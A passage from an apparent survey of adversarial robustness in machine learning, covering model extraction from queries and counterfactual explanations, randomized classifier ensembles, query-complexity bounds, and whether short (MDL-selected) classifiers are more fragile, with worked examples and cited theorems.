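All of this assumes that each answer is only a label. Some services also give counterfactual explanations, such as telling a rejected loan applicant the smallest change that would have led to approval. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), one such answer can be enough to recover all the parameters of a linear classifier if the service measures the change by Euclidean distance. The shortest path to a straight boundary is perpendicular to it, so the answer reveals the boundary's direction and a point on it.

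Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) use counterfactual answers to reconstruct decision trees exactly in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*. Their attack queries the centre of a region, finds the nearest boundary, cuts the region there and repeats until each region has only one label. A tree with ten thresholds on each of two features can divide the input space into 121 cells with alternating labels, and the attack then takes up to 241 queries. If all 20 thresholds are on one feature, the attack takes 41 queries.

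### If the defender can learn it, so can the attacker

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, approach the problem through learnability rather than by counting bits. Let H be the class of classifiers from which the defender's learning algorithm chooses. They call H efficiently learnable if, for any source of data, some algorithm comes as close as desired to the best classifier in H, using a number of examples and a running time that grow at most polynomially as the required accuracy and confidence rise.

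Their Theorem 2.1 assumes that H is efficiently learnable and that the defender has deployed ĥ, the best classifier in H for the task. An attacker can then efficiently build a copy that disagrees with ĥ on as small a share of inputs as desired. The attacker draws inputs from the same source as the defender, records the labels that ĥ gives them and runs the defender's learning algorithm on this data. Because ĥ is in H and fits these labels perfectly, the algorithm will bring the attacker's error as close to zero as desired. The defender may have had a harder task, learning from data that no classifier in H fits perfectly.

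The theorem applies to ĥ of any length. It assumes that the attacker knows H and has access to similar inputs, and a polynomial number of queries can still be very large. The theorem's measure of disagreement also covers only ordinary inputs, so the copy may be wrong about the altered emails a spammer might send.

Vorobeychik and Li tested the theorem on emails from Enron. They trained a spam filter, used it to label a sample of emails and gave the labelled emails to an attacker who ran the same learning algorithm. The algorithms they tested were naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from individual features, and the support vector machine (SVM), which separates the classes with the widest possible margin. The copies became accurate with enough data, as the theorem predicts, and the effect was much stronger for the SVM. They attributed the difference to the SVM being the better learning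 algorithm, which helps the attacker as much as the defender.

### Mixing two filters

A defender can also use a randomised ensemble of two classifiers. Let p be the probability of using the first, and let Δ be the share of inputs on which the two disagree. Vorobeychik and Li suppose that the attacker sees unlimited labelled inputs and fits a single deterministic classifier to them. They prove that the attacker's error in predicting the answers is exactly

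Δ · min(p, 1 − p).

Where the two filters agree, the attacker can predict the answer with certainty. Where they disagree, the attacker can do no better than predict the label of the filter that the defender uses more often. If the filters disagree on 6% of emails and the defender mixes them evenly, the attacker is wrong about 3% of the answers. (With more than two classifiers, the corresponding formula is only an upper bound.)

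This error comes from the coin toss, so even an attacker who had the complete code of both filters would be wrong just as often.

The defender pays for mixing if one filter is worse than the other. Let e₁ and e₂ be their error rates, with the second filter at least as good as the first. In Theorem 3.1, the defender chooses p to maximise

β · (attacker's error) − (1 − β) · (defender's error),

where β, between 0 and 1, expresses how much the defender cares about confusing the attacker. The best choice is an even mix if βΔ is greater than (1 − β)(e₁ − e₂), and the better filter alone if it is smaller. If the two sides are equal, any p up to ½ is equally good. Between p = 0 and p = ½, both errors rise in a straight line, so the best value lies at one end. Beyond ½, the attacker's error falls again while the defender's keeps rising.

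With error rates of 5% and 2% and a disagreement of 6%, the defender's best strategy changes at β = ⅓. A defender who gives the attacker's error less weight than that should always use the better filter, and one who gives it more should choose between the two filters with equal probability. Vorobeychik and Li found this surprising, because one might expect the probability of using the better filter to rise gradually as its advantage grows.

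In Theorem 3.1, confusing the attacker is valuable in itself. Vorobeychik and Li also model the damage from an attack. In a targeted attack, the attacker finds an input that is certain to fool one filter and fools the other with probability 1 − Δ. An even mix is then the best choice whatever the filters' error rates, and the attack succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2. In the example that is 97%, compared with 100% against a single filter. Two filters can disagree on at most e₁ + e₂ of inputs, so the more accurate they are, the less mixing helps.

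The 97% figure depends on the assumption that the filters disagree as often on an input made to fool one of them as on an ordinary input. This assumption can be far off, as with filters A and C from the earlier example, where no position within the spammer's reach fools both. However, Vorobeychik and Li point out that an attacker who knows enough to find an input that fools both filters succeeds every time.

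The analysis also covers indiscriminate attacks, which affect a broad range of inputs at once. The defender should usually use the better filter alone against these attacks. In one version of the model, mixing filters helps only if it draws the attacker towards a filter that is much harder to attack.

In a further experiment on the Enron emails, Vorobeychik and Li split the features into two sets, trained a filter on each and used each filter with equal probability. This made the attacker's copies noticeably worse, but the benefit faded as the defender trained on more emails. The filters were inaccurate and often disagreed when trained on little data, but they became more alike with plenty of data, so choosing between them at random made less difference.

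### How many queries does an attack need?

Attackers don't need a full copy of a model if they can learn which changes to its inputs cause errors. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) therefore counts the queries needed for a successful attack. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task, the source of the data and the learning algorithm, but not the training sample or any of the learner's random bits. After q queries, the attacker must commit to how it will change every input within the budget ε. The attack succeeds if it achieves at least half of the adversarial risk that an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier could achieve.

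Before any queries, the attacker faces many possible classifiers, one for each training sample the defender might have drawn. Let P be the largest probability, over these samples, that any single plan succeeds. If the attacker may fail with probability κ at most, then

q ≥ log₂( (1 − κ) / P ).

With q yes-or-no answers, the attacker can arrive at no more than 2^q different plans, each of which works with probability at most P. If no plan works against more than one in a million of the possible classifiers, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. Głuch and Urbanke describe this as a bound in terms of the entropy, or unpredictability, of the decision boundary. The number of possible models matters only if different models require different plans. Suppose a spammer can lower an email from 5 to 4, and every threshold the filter might have learned lies above 4. Lowering the email to 4 then fools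 all of these filters without any queries.

The bound is large for the nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores the training sample and gives each new input the label of the closest stored example. Głuch and Urbanke place two classes on parallel line segments in a plane, with a budget of one tenth of the distance between them. With about 2m examples scattered along the segments, the boundary between the classes is jagged, and its weak spots depend on where the examples lie. An attacker learns almost nothing about one place from an answer at a distant one. Głuch and Urbanke prove that the number of queries needed to come close enough to the full-knowledge result grows at least in proportion to m.

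A straight line separates the same two classes, and an attacker can find it with two binary searches, however many examples the defender used. This supports the suspicion that short models are easier to reconstruct, since a line takes only two numbers to describe, while the nearest-neighbour classifier stores its whole sample. But an SVM with enough data puts the line halfway between the segments, so its distance from each is five times the attacker's budget. Even after reconstructing the line, the attacker cannot move any example across it.

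Głuch and Urbanke's other example is a small neural network that squares its internal activations and is trained to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, in d dimensions. The network's boundary is an ellipsoid. In an experiment by other researchers with d = 500 and a million training examples, the estimated error on ordinary inputs was about 10⁻²⁰, yet perturbations of size about 0.18 were enough to fool the network on half of them. Głuch and Urbanke argue that an attacker needs at least on the order of d queries, because the task looks the same from every direction and so the weak spots could lie in any direction. They prove this for a simplified model in which all the errors lie in one randomly placed cap of a sphere, and conjecture that the real network is at least as hard to attack. Describing the ellipsoid takes about d² numbers, so they expect an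 attack with on the order of d² queries to succeed.

Higher accuracy can also raise the bound, but slowly. Suppose a learner has an error rate of one in a million and an adversarial risk of one half, and each input within the attacker's reach has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being misclassified. Another of their theorems then guarantees only that the attacker needs at least 18 queries.

### Uncertainty and length

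In these results, the attacker's uncertainty about which model the defender has learned protects the classifier. Głuch and Urbanke note that an attacker who has the training sample needs no queries if the learner is deterministic, since running the learner again produces the same classifier. An attacker also needs no queries to reconstruct a published model, even one as long as a neural network with billions of weights.

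The average length of a learner's models limits the attacker's uncertainty about which one it selected. The entropy of a randomly selected model is at most its average code length, so a learner whose models average 20 bits leaves the attacker with at most 20 bits of uncertainty. A learner whose models average a million bits may leave anywhere from zero to a million bits of uncertainty.

Some of a model's length may also be redundant. Khouna and colleagues attacked random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and found that the number of queries grew more slowly than the number of nodes. A smaller tree can often compute the same function as a large forest, and the attacker only has to find that tree. Even very long models can be partly reconstructed. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) cites work from 2024 that recovered part of the weights of commercial large language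 models from their answers.

A short model can be hard to reconstruct from its answers if it contains a random key. Cryptographers believe they can build pseudorandom functions, which are short programs that use a secret key to produce outputs no feasible computation can distinguish from coin tosses. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) explains why no efficient learner can learn such a function from queries. Suppose a learner could efficiently predict the function's value on a new input after a feasible number of queries. The same learner would do no better than guessing on a truly random function. Its success would therefore distinguish the two functions, so the first would not be pseudorandom.

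The counting argument still holds in principle for a 128-bit key, since a little over 128 answers would normally be enough to identify it. But no known method lets the attacker find the key much faster than trying all 2¹²⁸ possibilities. A 20-bit key would not give this protection, because a computer can try all of the roughly one million possible keys almost instantly.

This does not contradict Theorem 2.1 of Vorobeychik and Li. If no efficient learner can find a function from its answers, the defender cannot have found it by learning either, and must have added the key deliberately. The defender could, for example, use the key to choose which of two good filters classifies each message. The combined filter would be deterministic and only slightly longer than the two filters and the key, yet an attacker could not predict which filter would classify a new message. Sending the same message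 again would give the same answer, but for each altered version the filter would in effect be chosen at random again.

The secret can also be kept outside the classifier. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) gives a construction in which the source of the data attaches a digital signature to every genuine input, and the classifier checks it. To alter an input, an attacker would have to forge a signature, which is not possible with limited computing power, even with the classifier's full code. This works only if the source can sign its inputs, so it would not help a camera that photographs stop signs.

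An ordinary MDL learner has no key. All of the attacker's uncertainty comes from the training data, and an attacker with the same code and similar data can run the same selection. If a short rule fits the data well, the attacker will often arrive at that rule or one close to it. Short models chosen by MDL are therefore probably easier to reconstruct than most, but a defender can remedy this with a key of 128 bits or so, without giving up the preference for short models. (Adding noise to the answers is another defence, which designers of neural networks have used against query attacks.)

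### A malware attack that used MDL

*Towards a Robust Classifier* (Asadi and Varadharajan, 2019) may look like direct evidence against MDL, because it used MDL to attack a malware detector. The detector judges Windows programs by which of 22,761 system functions they call. Asadi and Varadharajan collected programs that the detector accepted as harmless and used MDL to compress this collection into a table of frequent patterns of calls. To make each malicious program resemble the harmless ones, they added the pattern from the table that gave the altered program the shortest encoding. They never removed calls, which was meant to keep the malware working. The share of malicious programs that got past the detector rose from 8.16% to 78.24%.

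The detector, however, was an ordinary neural network with three hidden layers. The attacker used MDL, but the detector was not selected with it, so the result doesn't show whether MDL-selected classifiers are easier to fool. The attacker also didn't reconstruct the network and needed only a table of what it accepted, so a model that is hard to copy may still be easy to evade. To test MDL itself, researchers would run the same attack, with the same number of queries, on an MDL-selected detector and on a longer one of equal accuracy.

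## Does a robust classifier have to be more complex than an accurate one?

An attacker who already has the classifier doesn't need to reconstruct it, so a short model is at a disadvantage against this attacker only if its boundary runs too close to ordinary inputs. A short model can avoid this, as Filter B does with a single threshold. But there may be tasks for which every robust classifier is longer than the shortest accurate one, and a learner that prefers short models might then choose a fragile one.

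Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, asks why ordinary training produces networks that are accurate and withstand random noise but lose accuracy under worst-case perturbations. Other researchers had suggested that learning a robust classifier takes more data or more computation. Nakkiran examines a third explanation: the robust classifier itself has to be more complex, so a learner that searches only among simple classifiers can never find it. Nakkiran proves with two constructions that this can happen.

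### Adding up pixels

In the first construction, an input is a list of n numbers, each −1 or +1, and the correct label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability. Each number independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. "Simple" here means linear, so the classifier multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds the results and outputs the sign of the total. The attacker may change every number by up to ε.

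Suppose the inputs are pictures of 200 × 200 pixels, so n is 40,000, with −1 for black and +1 for white. In pictures with the label +1, the sum of the pixels averages 800, with a standard deviation of 200. A rule that adds up all the pixels and answers with the sign is wrong only when the sum falls at least four standard deviations below its average, which happens in about one in 30,000 pictures. Random noise of up to ½ on every pixel mostly cancels out, and raises the error rate only to about one in 16,000. But an attacker who shifts every pixel by ½ in the same direction moves the sum by 20,000, and the rule fails practically every time. Even a shift of 0.03 per pixel, which is 1.5% of the distance between black and white, makes the rule misclassify about 98% of pictures.

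Other weights don't solve the problem. The total favours the correct label by at most 0.02 · Σ|wᵢ| on average, where the wᵢ are the weights, and the attacker can move it by ε · Σ|wᵢ|. Once ε exceeds 0.02, the attacker can overturn the average lead. From this, Nakkiran derives a minimum adversarial risk for every linear classifier, which does not shrink as n grows. At ε = ½ the guaranteed minimum is only about 11%, but a linear rule that avoids the attack tends to be inaccurate to begin with:

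| Rule | Error without attack | Error with random noise up to ½ | Adversarial risk at ε = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of one pixel | 49% | 49% | 49% |
| Sign of the sum of 101 pixels | 42% | 42% | almost 100% |
| Sign of the sum of all 40,000 | 0.003% | 0.006% | almost 100% |
| Round each pixel to −1 or +1, then take the sign of the sum | 0.003% | 0.003% | 0.003% |

For rules that add up a chosen set of pixels, Nakkiran proves that

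adversarial risk + (ordinary error)^γ ≥ 1,

where γ is a constant that depends on ε but not on n. As the ordinary error approaches 0, the adversarial risk therefore has to approach 1. The rule in the last row escapes this trade-off because it isn't linear. A white pixel that the attacker has lowered from 1 to ½ still rounds to 1, so the perturbation has no effect.

Linear does not mean short, however. As a computer program, the robust rule is only one instruction longer than the fragile one. Yet this small difference can be enough to make MDL choose the fragile rule. The training pictures contain only the values −1 and +1, so the two rules agree on all of them and need the same list of exceptions. The rounding instruction costs a few bits and saves none, so MDL leaves it out, however many pictures it gets. (A language with a built-in instruction for counting white pixels might express the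 robust rule just as briefly.)

Including perturbed pictures in the training data would reverse the choice. With 1,000 ordinary pictures and 1,000 perturbed ones, the fragile rule gets about half of the 2,000 wrong. Listing its exceptions then takes about 2,000 bits, as many as sending the raw labels, so the rounding instruction saves many times more bits than it adds.

### A clue that the attacker can erase

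In the second construction, the robust classifier is far more complex than the fragile one. Let z be a string of n random bits, and let g be a fixed function that assigns the label 0 or 1 to each string. The input consists of z and one additional number, which is 0 if the label is 0 and ε if the label is 1. Without an attack, a classifier that uses only the additional number is never wrong. But an attacker with budget ε can make that number the same for both labels, so a robust classifier has to compute g(z) from z. It can do this when ε is small, because rounding the perturbed values recovers the bits of z.

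Nakkiran chooses g so that any algorithm that does noticeably better than guessing needs a running time that grows exponentially with n. A randomly chosen function has this property. A more elaborate version spreads the clue over many coordinates, so that the simple rule also withstands random noise.

Complexity here means running time, but for a random g, a counting argument gives a similar result for description length. With n = 30, a table of all the values of g takes about a billion bits. For almost every such g, no description shorter than 30 million bits gets even 60% of the inputs right, because there are too few short descriptions to approximate more than a tiny share of the possible functions. The rule that reads the clue takes only a few bits, so selecting by MDL would give that rule. Some other functions have short descriptions but take far too long to compute, so the robust classifier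 is short but too slow to use.

Nakkiran concedes that functions this hard are unlikely to occur in nature, and suggests that a more realistic g would be too hard only for neural networks of a certain size. The constructions prove that robustness can require complexity, but not that it does so for photographs or emails. They also weaken the rival explanation that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is built into the task, because in both constructions a classifier outside the simple class is both accurate and robust. Nakkiran also points out that people seem to recognise images robustly, so robust classifiers for images presumably exist.

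### Networks that use only the simplest feature

Standard training methods tend to find simple models even when the network could represent complicated ones. Researchers call this simplicity bias and often credit it for neural networks' good performance on new data. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested whether it also makes networks fragile.

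They built datasets from features whose simplicity they could measure. A feature is simpler if the best boundary for it needs fewer linear pieces. In a linear feature, one class lies between −1 and −0.1 and the other between 0.1 and 1, so one threshold separates them. In a slab feature, the classes alternate, so five slabs take four thresholds and seven slabs take six. One dataset has one linear feature and 49 five-slab features, and each of the 50 is enough to predict the label perfectly. A classifier that averages the evidence from all 50 would be hard to fool, because the attacker would have to change many features at once, and the distance this takes grows with the square root of the number of features changed.

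The trained networks used only the linear feature. Shah and colleagues found that shuffling its values among the examples reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all 49 slab features had no effect. They got the same result with 249 slab features, and with several network designs and training methods. Once the linear feature was removed, the networks reached 100% accuracy using the slabs, so they were able to learn them. Shah and colleagues also prove that, for a simplified version of the data with one linear feature, one three-slab feature and d − 2 noise features, training a network with one hidden layer makes its weights on the linear feature roughly √d times as large as those on the slab feature.

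This makes the networks easy to attack. Adding the same small perturbation to every input ruined their performance, and 99.6% of the perturbation's budget went into the linear feature. Networks of different designs had nearly the same weakness, so a perturbation made for one also worked on the others.

The results were similar for images. Shah and colleagues joined a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car, and a handwritten 1 to a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks ignored the photographs, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

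Simplicity bias and MDL can lead to different classifiers, though, as one of the experiments shows. In this dataset, the linear feature predicts the label only 95% of the time, while each of 49 seven-slab features predicts it perfectly. The networks still relied on the linear feature and reached about 95% accuracy, even after a search through 180 combinations of training settings. MDL would instead select a rule based on one slab feature. This rule needs five more thresholds than the linear rule, or perhaps 100 bits, but has no exceptions. The linear rule has about 2,000 exceptions among the 40,000 training examples, and listing them takes about 11,500 bits. MDL would still miss the robust classifier that combines them all, because a second feature would add bits without removing any exceptions.

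Shah and colleagues then tried adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed examples generated during training. They used data with ten five-slab features and ten seven-slab features. A classifier that uses all 20 could withstand perturbations of up to about 0.62, and one that uses only the five-slab features could withstand up to about 0.30. Adversarially trained networks with 1,000 units per layer were perfectly accurate under attack up to a perturbation budget of 0.25. They did this by combining several five-slab features, but still ignored all the seven-slab ones. At budgets of 0.30 and above, training failed and the networks did no better than guessing.

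On the joined images, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from almost zero to between 98% and 99%, with practically no loss of ordinary accuracy. The networks still ignored the photographs, and Shah and colleagues emphasise that adversarial training did not remove this bias. But their explanation of fragility is incomplete, because the handwritten digit alone was enough for a classifier to be highly robust to attacks of this size. The first networks were therefore fragile because of how they used the simple feature, and not just because they ignored the complex one.

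### When the distance measure becomes known only after training

An attacker may alter a few pixels, or shift or rotate the whole image slightly, and no single distance measure covers all of these changes. *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (Döttling, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) constructs a task in which a small model can be robust under any one distance measure if the learner knows the measure in advance, but no small model is robust if the attacker chooses the measure after training. "Small" refers to the number of bits in the stored model, so the result applies directly to description length.

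In the simplest version, each input consists of three copies of its label, each encrypted with a different, very long key. The learner has all three keys and decides which to store in the model. The distance measure lets the attacker replace one copy but not the other two. A learner that knows the measure can store the key to a copy the attacker can't replace, and the classifier will always be right. A learner that doesn't know the measure can store all three keys and have the classifier take a majority vote, since at most one copy is false. But if the model has room for only one key, the classifier has to rely on one copy. The attacker then chooses a measure that lets it replace that copy with an encryption of the wrong label.

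The general version has n copies and keys of ℓ bits. A model of ℓ bits is enough if the learner knows the measure, and nℓ bits are enough for any measure in the class. For every model smaller than nℓ/2 bits, some measure lets the attacker succeed. With 100 copies and keys of a million bits, one million bits are enough for a known measure, but an unknown one requires at least 50 million. The attacker finds out which copies matter by sending queries in which one copy after another has the wrong label and checking whether the answers change. Döttling and colleagues use encryption in which an incomplete key is useless, so the model can't save space by storing fragments. The result relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and covers only classifiers that run in a feasible time.

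The task is artificial, but here, as in the other tasks, the robust classifier contains parts that make no difference on ordinary inputs, such as a rounding step, 49 further features or 99 further keys. A learner that selects for brevity removes such parts unless the training data include the attacks they help against. This is the best argument that MDL selects against robustness. It applies when the evidence for a label is redundant, or when ordinary inputs never test the part of the rule that an attacker will test. It does not apply to cases like Filters A and B, where the robust rule is as short as the fragile one.

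### Experiments in which simpler classifiers were more robust

Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, found that networks became more robust as their task became simpler. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and adversarially trained the same type of network with different numbers of labels. One network might learn only "dog" and "other", while another learned all ten classes. They then tested every network on the same yes-or-no question, such as whether an image showed a dog, and counted a perturbation as successful only if it changed the answer, so mistaking a cat for an aeroplane did not count against the ten-class network.

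Over 20 repetitions with different orderings of the classes, accuracy under attack fell as the number of labels rose. Cutting the labels from ten to six made little difference, but cutting them to four or two helped considerably. In ordinary training, without attacks, the additional labels slightly improved accuracy. The comparison is careful, but "simple" here means having few possible answers. The networks had practically the same number of weights, so the experiment doesn't compare short models with long ones.

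Qian and colleagues also combined ten yes-or-no networks, one for each class, into a single classifier that picks the class whose network gives the highest score. Under one standard attack, this raised accuracy from 61.5% to 63.5% for an 18-layer network, and from 47.4% to 55.4% for a smaller one. They attribute the improvement to perturbations that fool one of the ten networks having little effect on the others. But the combined classifier has about ten times as many weights as the single network it outperforms, so unless most of those weights are redundant, the more robust classifier also has the longer description. A fairer test of simplicity would compare it with an ensemble of ten ordinary ten-class networks.

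Size alone doesn't guarantee robustness either. In the same experiments, a 50-layer network reached 61.2% accuracy under attack, about the same as the 18-layer one, although both did much better than the small network. Nakkiran cites earlier work by Aleksander Madry and colleagues in which larger networks were more robust, but only up to a point. Shah and colleagues found the same pattern with adversarial training. Networks with 200 units per layer failed at a budget of 0.2, those with 1,000 succeeded at 0.25, and increasing the width to 2,000 brought no further improvement. These results fit the idea that a robust classifier needs a minimum capacity, but they don't measure description length, since a large network can compute a function with a short description.

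A more direct challenge comes from a classifier based on algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Hernández-Orozco, Zenil and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic Probability-guided Supervised Machine Learning on Non-differentiable Spaces*, tested it on 32 × 32-pixel black-and-white images. Each image shows how a cellular automaton develops. The automaton is a row of cells that repeatedly update their colours by a fixed rule, based on each cell's current colour and those of its two neighbours. The classifier has to identify which of eleven rules produced the image.

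The classifier stores one pattern of 16 × 16 pixels for each rule. It assigns an image to the pattern that leaves the fewest additional bits needed to describe the image. To estimate this number, the software cuts the image into small blocks and adds up the estimated complexity, taken from a table, of the blocks that the pattern doesn't contain. The classifier was right on 98.1% of the test images, compared with 98.8% for a neural network designed for this kind of task.

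Hernández-Orozco and colleagues then flipped every pixel of all 1,375 test images, one at a time, and counted how often the classification changed. It changed 15,125 times for the complexity-based classifier (about 1% of all pixels) and 190,850 times for the network (13.56%).

These percentages don't give the adversarial risk, because an attacker needs only one vulnerable pixel in each image. The complexity-based classifier has an average of eleven vulnerable pixels per image. An attacker who may flip one pixel can change its answer on every image if those pixels are spread evenly, but on as few as 15 of the 1,375 images if they are concentrated. For the network, the number could be anywhere from 187 to all 1,375. The complexity-based classifier is clearly less sensitive to a random flip and may well be harder to attack, but the averages don't show whether it is harder to attack.

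The experiment also provides little evidence about brevity. All the stored patterns have the same size, and training chose them to shorten the description of the images, which corresponds only to the second part of the MDL sum, L(D | H). Training did not reward a short L(H). The robustness could also come from the way the score is built, since a flipped pixel affects only the block that contains it. One could separate these explanations by keeping the block-by-block scoring and replacing the complexity estimates with a cruder measure, such as the number of differing blocks. The experiment also used only one comparison network, one artificial task and single-pixel changes, which is a narrow basis for a general conclusion.

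### Two theorems about learning from misleading data

Two further results sometimes appear in this debate, although neither involves an attacker who alters the inputs of a finished classifier. In *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2007), the problem is that MDL can keep choosing a bad classifier however much data it gets. If the best classifier available has an error rate of μ, the one that MDL chooses can have any error rate from μ up to H(μ)/2, where

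H(μ) = μ log₂(1/μ) + (1 − μ) log₂(1/(1 − μ)).

The gap is largest at μ = 20%, where MDL can end up with an error rate of almost 36%.

The proof uses one good classifier and an infinite list of bad ones. Suppose the good one errs on 20% of inputs. The bad ones are always right on easy inputs but guess at random on hard ones. If 70% of inputs are hard, their error rate is 35%. Among 10,000 examples, about 7,000 are hard, and far enough down the list there will be a bad classifier that guessed all of them correctly. Naming that classifier takes a little over 7,000 bits, and there are no exceptions to list. The good classifier has a very short name, but listing its 2,000 exceptions takes about 7,200 bits. MDL therefore selects the bad classifier, which will be wrong on 35% of new inputs. With more data, another bad classifier further down the list will fit every example.

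So MDL fails here by choosing a model that is too long, as in Zhu and Srebro's worst cases. Grünwald and Langford show that a stronger preference for short models solves the problem. Their alternative rule minimises

training error + √((ln(1/P) + ln m) / 2m),

where P is the prior probability of the classifier and m is the number of examples. In the case above, the lucky classifier scores about 0.49 and the good one about 0.22, so the rule chooses the good one.

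The result requires a class of classifiers rich enough to fit any labels on arbitrarily large sets of inputs. The model must also be wrong about the noise, assuming that a classifier errs equally often on all inputs when some are harder than others. Bayesian averaging can fail in the same way, with an error rate of up to about 26% when the best is 20%. These errors occur on new inputs that come from the same source as the training data and that nobody has tampered with. Grünwald and Langford acknowledge that this exact problem is unlikely to arise in practice, but think that related failures may occur.

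The other result is the "simplicity bubble" of Abrahão, Zenil and colleagues (2021), in *A Simplicity Bubble Problem in Formal-Theoretic Learning Systems*. When a dataset is much simpler than the process that generated it, a learner can find a simple model that passes all its tests, including those on held-out data, and rate that model as the best possible. The model then fails to predict fresh data from the same process. Abrahão and colleagues prove that for every learning algorithm, some sufficiently large datasets have this effect. They also prove that, under a prior that favours data with short descriptions, such a dataset is at least as probable as any other particular dataset of the same size or larger, up to a constant factor that depends on the learner.

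A deceptive dataset can be as probable as any other single dataset and still be unlikely, because there are a great many datasets and the constant factor may be very small. The size at which the theorem takes effect is given by the busy beaver function, which grows faster than any function a computer program can calculate, so the theorem offers no practical threshold for real data. Abrahão and colleagues prove it for predicting numerical values and say that it extends easily to classification. Even then, it would apply to a learner whose training data misrepresent what comes later, whereas an attacker who perturbs a stop sign can fool a classifier even if its training data represented ordinary stop signs perfectly.

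## When does a random mixture beat every classifier in it?

In matching pennies, two players each secretly place a coin heads or tails up, then reveal both. One player wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. An opponent who has worked out a player's pattern wins every game, but a player who tosses the coin wins half the games on average, whatever the opponent does.

When a coin toss chooses between filters A and C, a spammer has to guess which one it will select, because moving the spam email down to 4 fools only Filter A and moving it up to 6 fools only Filter C. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that a mixture can beat all of its members against a white-box attacker only if some inputs force the attacker to guess in this way.

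### The matching penny gap

Suppose a mixture draws each of its classifiers with a fixed probability, and x is an input with correct label y. Let V be the total probability of the classifiers that an attacker can fool at x, using a different perturbation for each if necessary. Let J be the largest total probability of classifiers that a single perturbation of x can fool. The matching penny gap at x is V − J.

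For an even mixture of filters A and C, V is 1 at the spam email and J is ½, so the gap is ½. For the earlier mixture of Filter A (with probability 0.4) and Filter B, the attacker can fool only Filter A, so V and J are both 0.4 and the gap is 0.

The main theorem is an exact formula:

risk of the mixture = average risk of its members − average gap,

where "risk" means adversarial risk and the members' average uses the mixture's probabilities. The proof compares two ways of averaging. At a given input, a deterministic member has a worst-case loss of 1 if the attacker can fool it and 0 otherwise, so the members' average worst-case loss is V. The mixture's loss at an altered input x′ is the total probability of the members that get x′ wrong. The attacker picks the x′ that makes this total largest, which gives J. Averaged over all inputs, V becomes the members' average risk and J becomes the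 mixture's risk.

J never exceeds V, so a mixture is never riskier than its members on average. Filters A and C each have a risk of 0.5. The gap between V and J is 0.5 at the spam email and 0 at the legitimate one, which averages 0.25, so the mixture's risk is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

V is also the expected loss if the attacker sees which classifier was drawn before choosing a perturbation. The gap is therefore how much the defender's expected loss falls at each input when the attacker has to choose before the draw.

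Doing better than the average member is not enough, because the defender could simply use the best one. A mixture beats the best classifier in its class if and only if

average gap > members' average risk − lowest risk in the class.

The mixture of filters A and B fails this test because its gap is 0 and its members' average risk is 0.2 higher than Filter B's. If two classifiers tie for the lowest risk, the right-hand side is 0 for any mixture of the two, so any positive gap is enough for the mixture to beat both.

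### Four points and two lines

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues illustrate this with linear classifiers, which divide a plane with a straight line. Half of all inputs lie at the point (0, 1) and have the label +1. The rest are split equally among three points with the label −1. The budget ε is 1, so a classifier withstands attack at a point only if the point is on the correct side of the line and more than 1 unit from it.

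To get the risk below 1/3, a line would have to protect (0, 1) and at least two of the other points. It cannot protect (0, 1) together with (−2.7, 1.1) and (2.7, 1.1), because (0, 1) lies almost exactly between them. The harder case is (0, 1) with (−2.7, 1.1) and (0, −2). Let the classifier label a point (u, v) by the sign of w₁u + w₂v + b, with w₁² + w₂² = 1, so that the size of this score is the distance to the line. Protecting the three points requires

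- w₂ + b > 1,
- 2.7w₁ − 1.1w₂ − b > 1,
- 2w₂ − b > 1.

Adding the first and third conditions gives w₂ > 2/3. Adding the first and second gives 2.7w₁ − 0.1w₂ > 2, so w₁ > 0.765. Then w₁² + w₂² is at least 1.03, which contradicts the assumption that the sum equals 1. The mirrored argument rules out the remaining combination.

Several lines reach 1/3. One is f₁, with the score 0.8u + 0.6v + 0.45, and another is its mirror image f₂, with the score −0.8u + 0.6v + 0.45. The table shows their losses under attack:

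| Point | Label | Share of inputs | f₁ | f₂ | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | +1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−2.7, 1.1) | −1 | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| (2.7, 1.1) | −1 | 1/6 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| (0, −2) | −1 | 1/6 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Adversarial risk | | | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

The mixture does better because of the point (0, −2). This point is 0.75 from each line, so the attacker can push it across either one, but crossing both at once would take a move of at least 1.25, which exceeds the budget. The gap there is ½ and the average gap is 1/12, so the mixture's risk is 1/3 − 1/12 = 1/4. Uneven mixtures of f₁ and f₂ also have a risk below 1/3, but the even mixture has the lowest.

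The comparison covers only straight lines. A circle of radius 1.3 around (0, 1) would classify all four points correctly under any attack within the budget.

### From full protection to none

In the most favourable case, every classifier has an adversarial risk of 1 and the mixture has a risk of 0. Suppose every input lies at the same point of a plane and has the label 1. The class contains one classifier for each line that touches the circle of radius ε around this point. Each classifier answers 1 on the inner side of its line and 0 on the line or beyond it. The attacker can fool any one classifier by moving the input to the point where its line touches the circle, so each has a risk of 1. That move fools no other classifier, so an even mixture of k classifiers has a risk of 1/k. If the defender draws the line's direction uniformly from all directions, the attacker has probability 0 of picking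 the right point, so the mixture's risk is 0.

The risk of 0 depends on the lines only just touching the circle. With a budget 10% larger, a single move fools every line whose direction is within about 25 degrees of the move's direction, and the risk rises to about 14%. A classifier that always outputs 1 would also have a risk of 0 here, at any budget.

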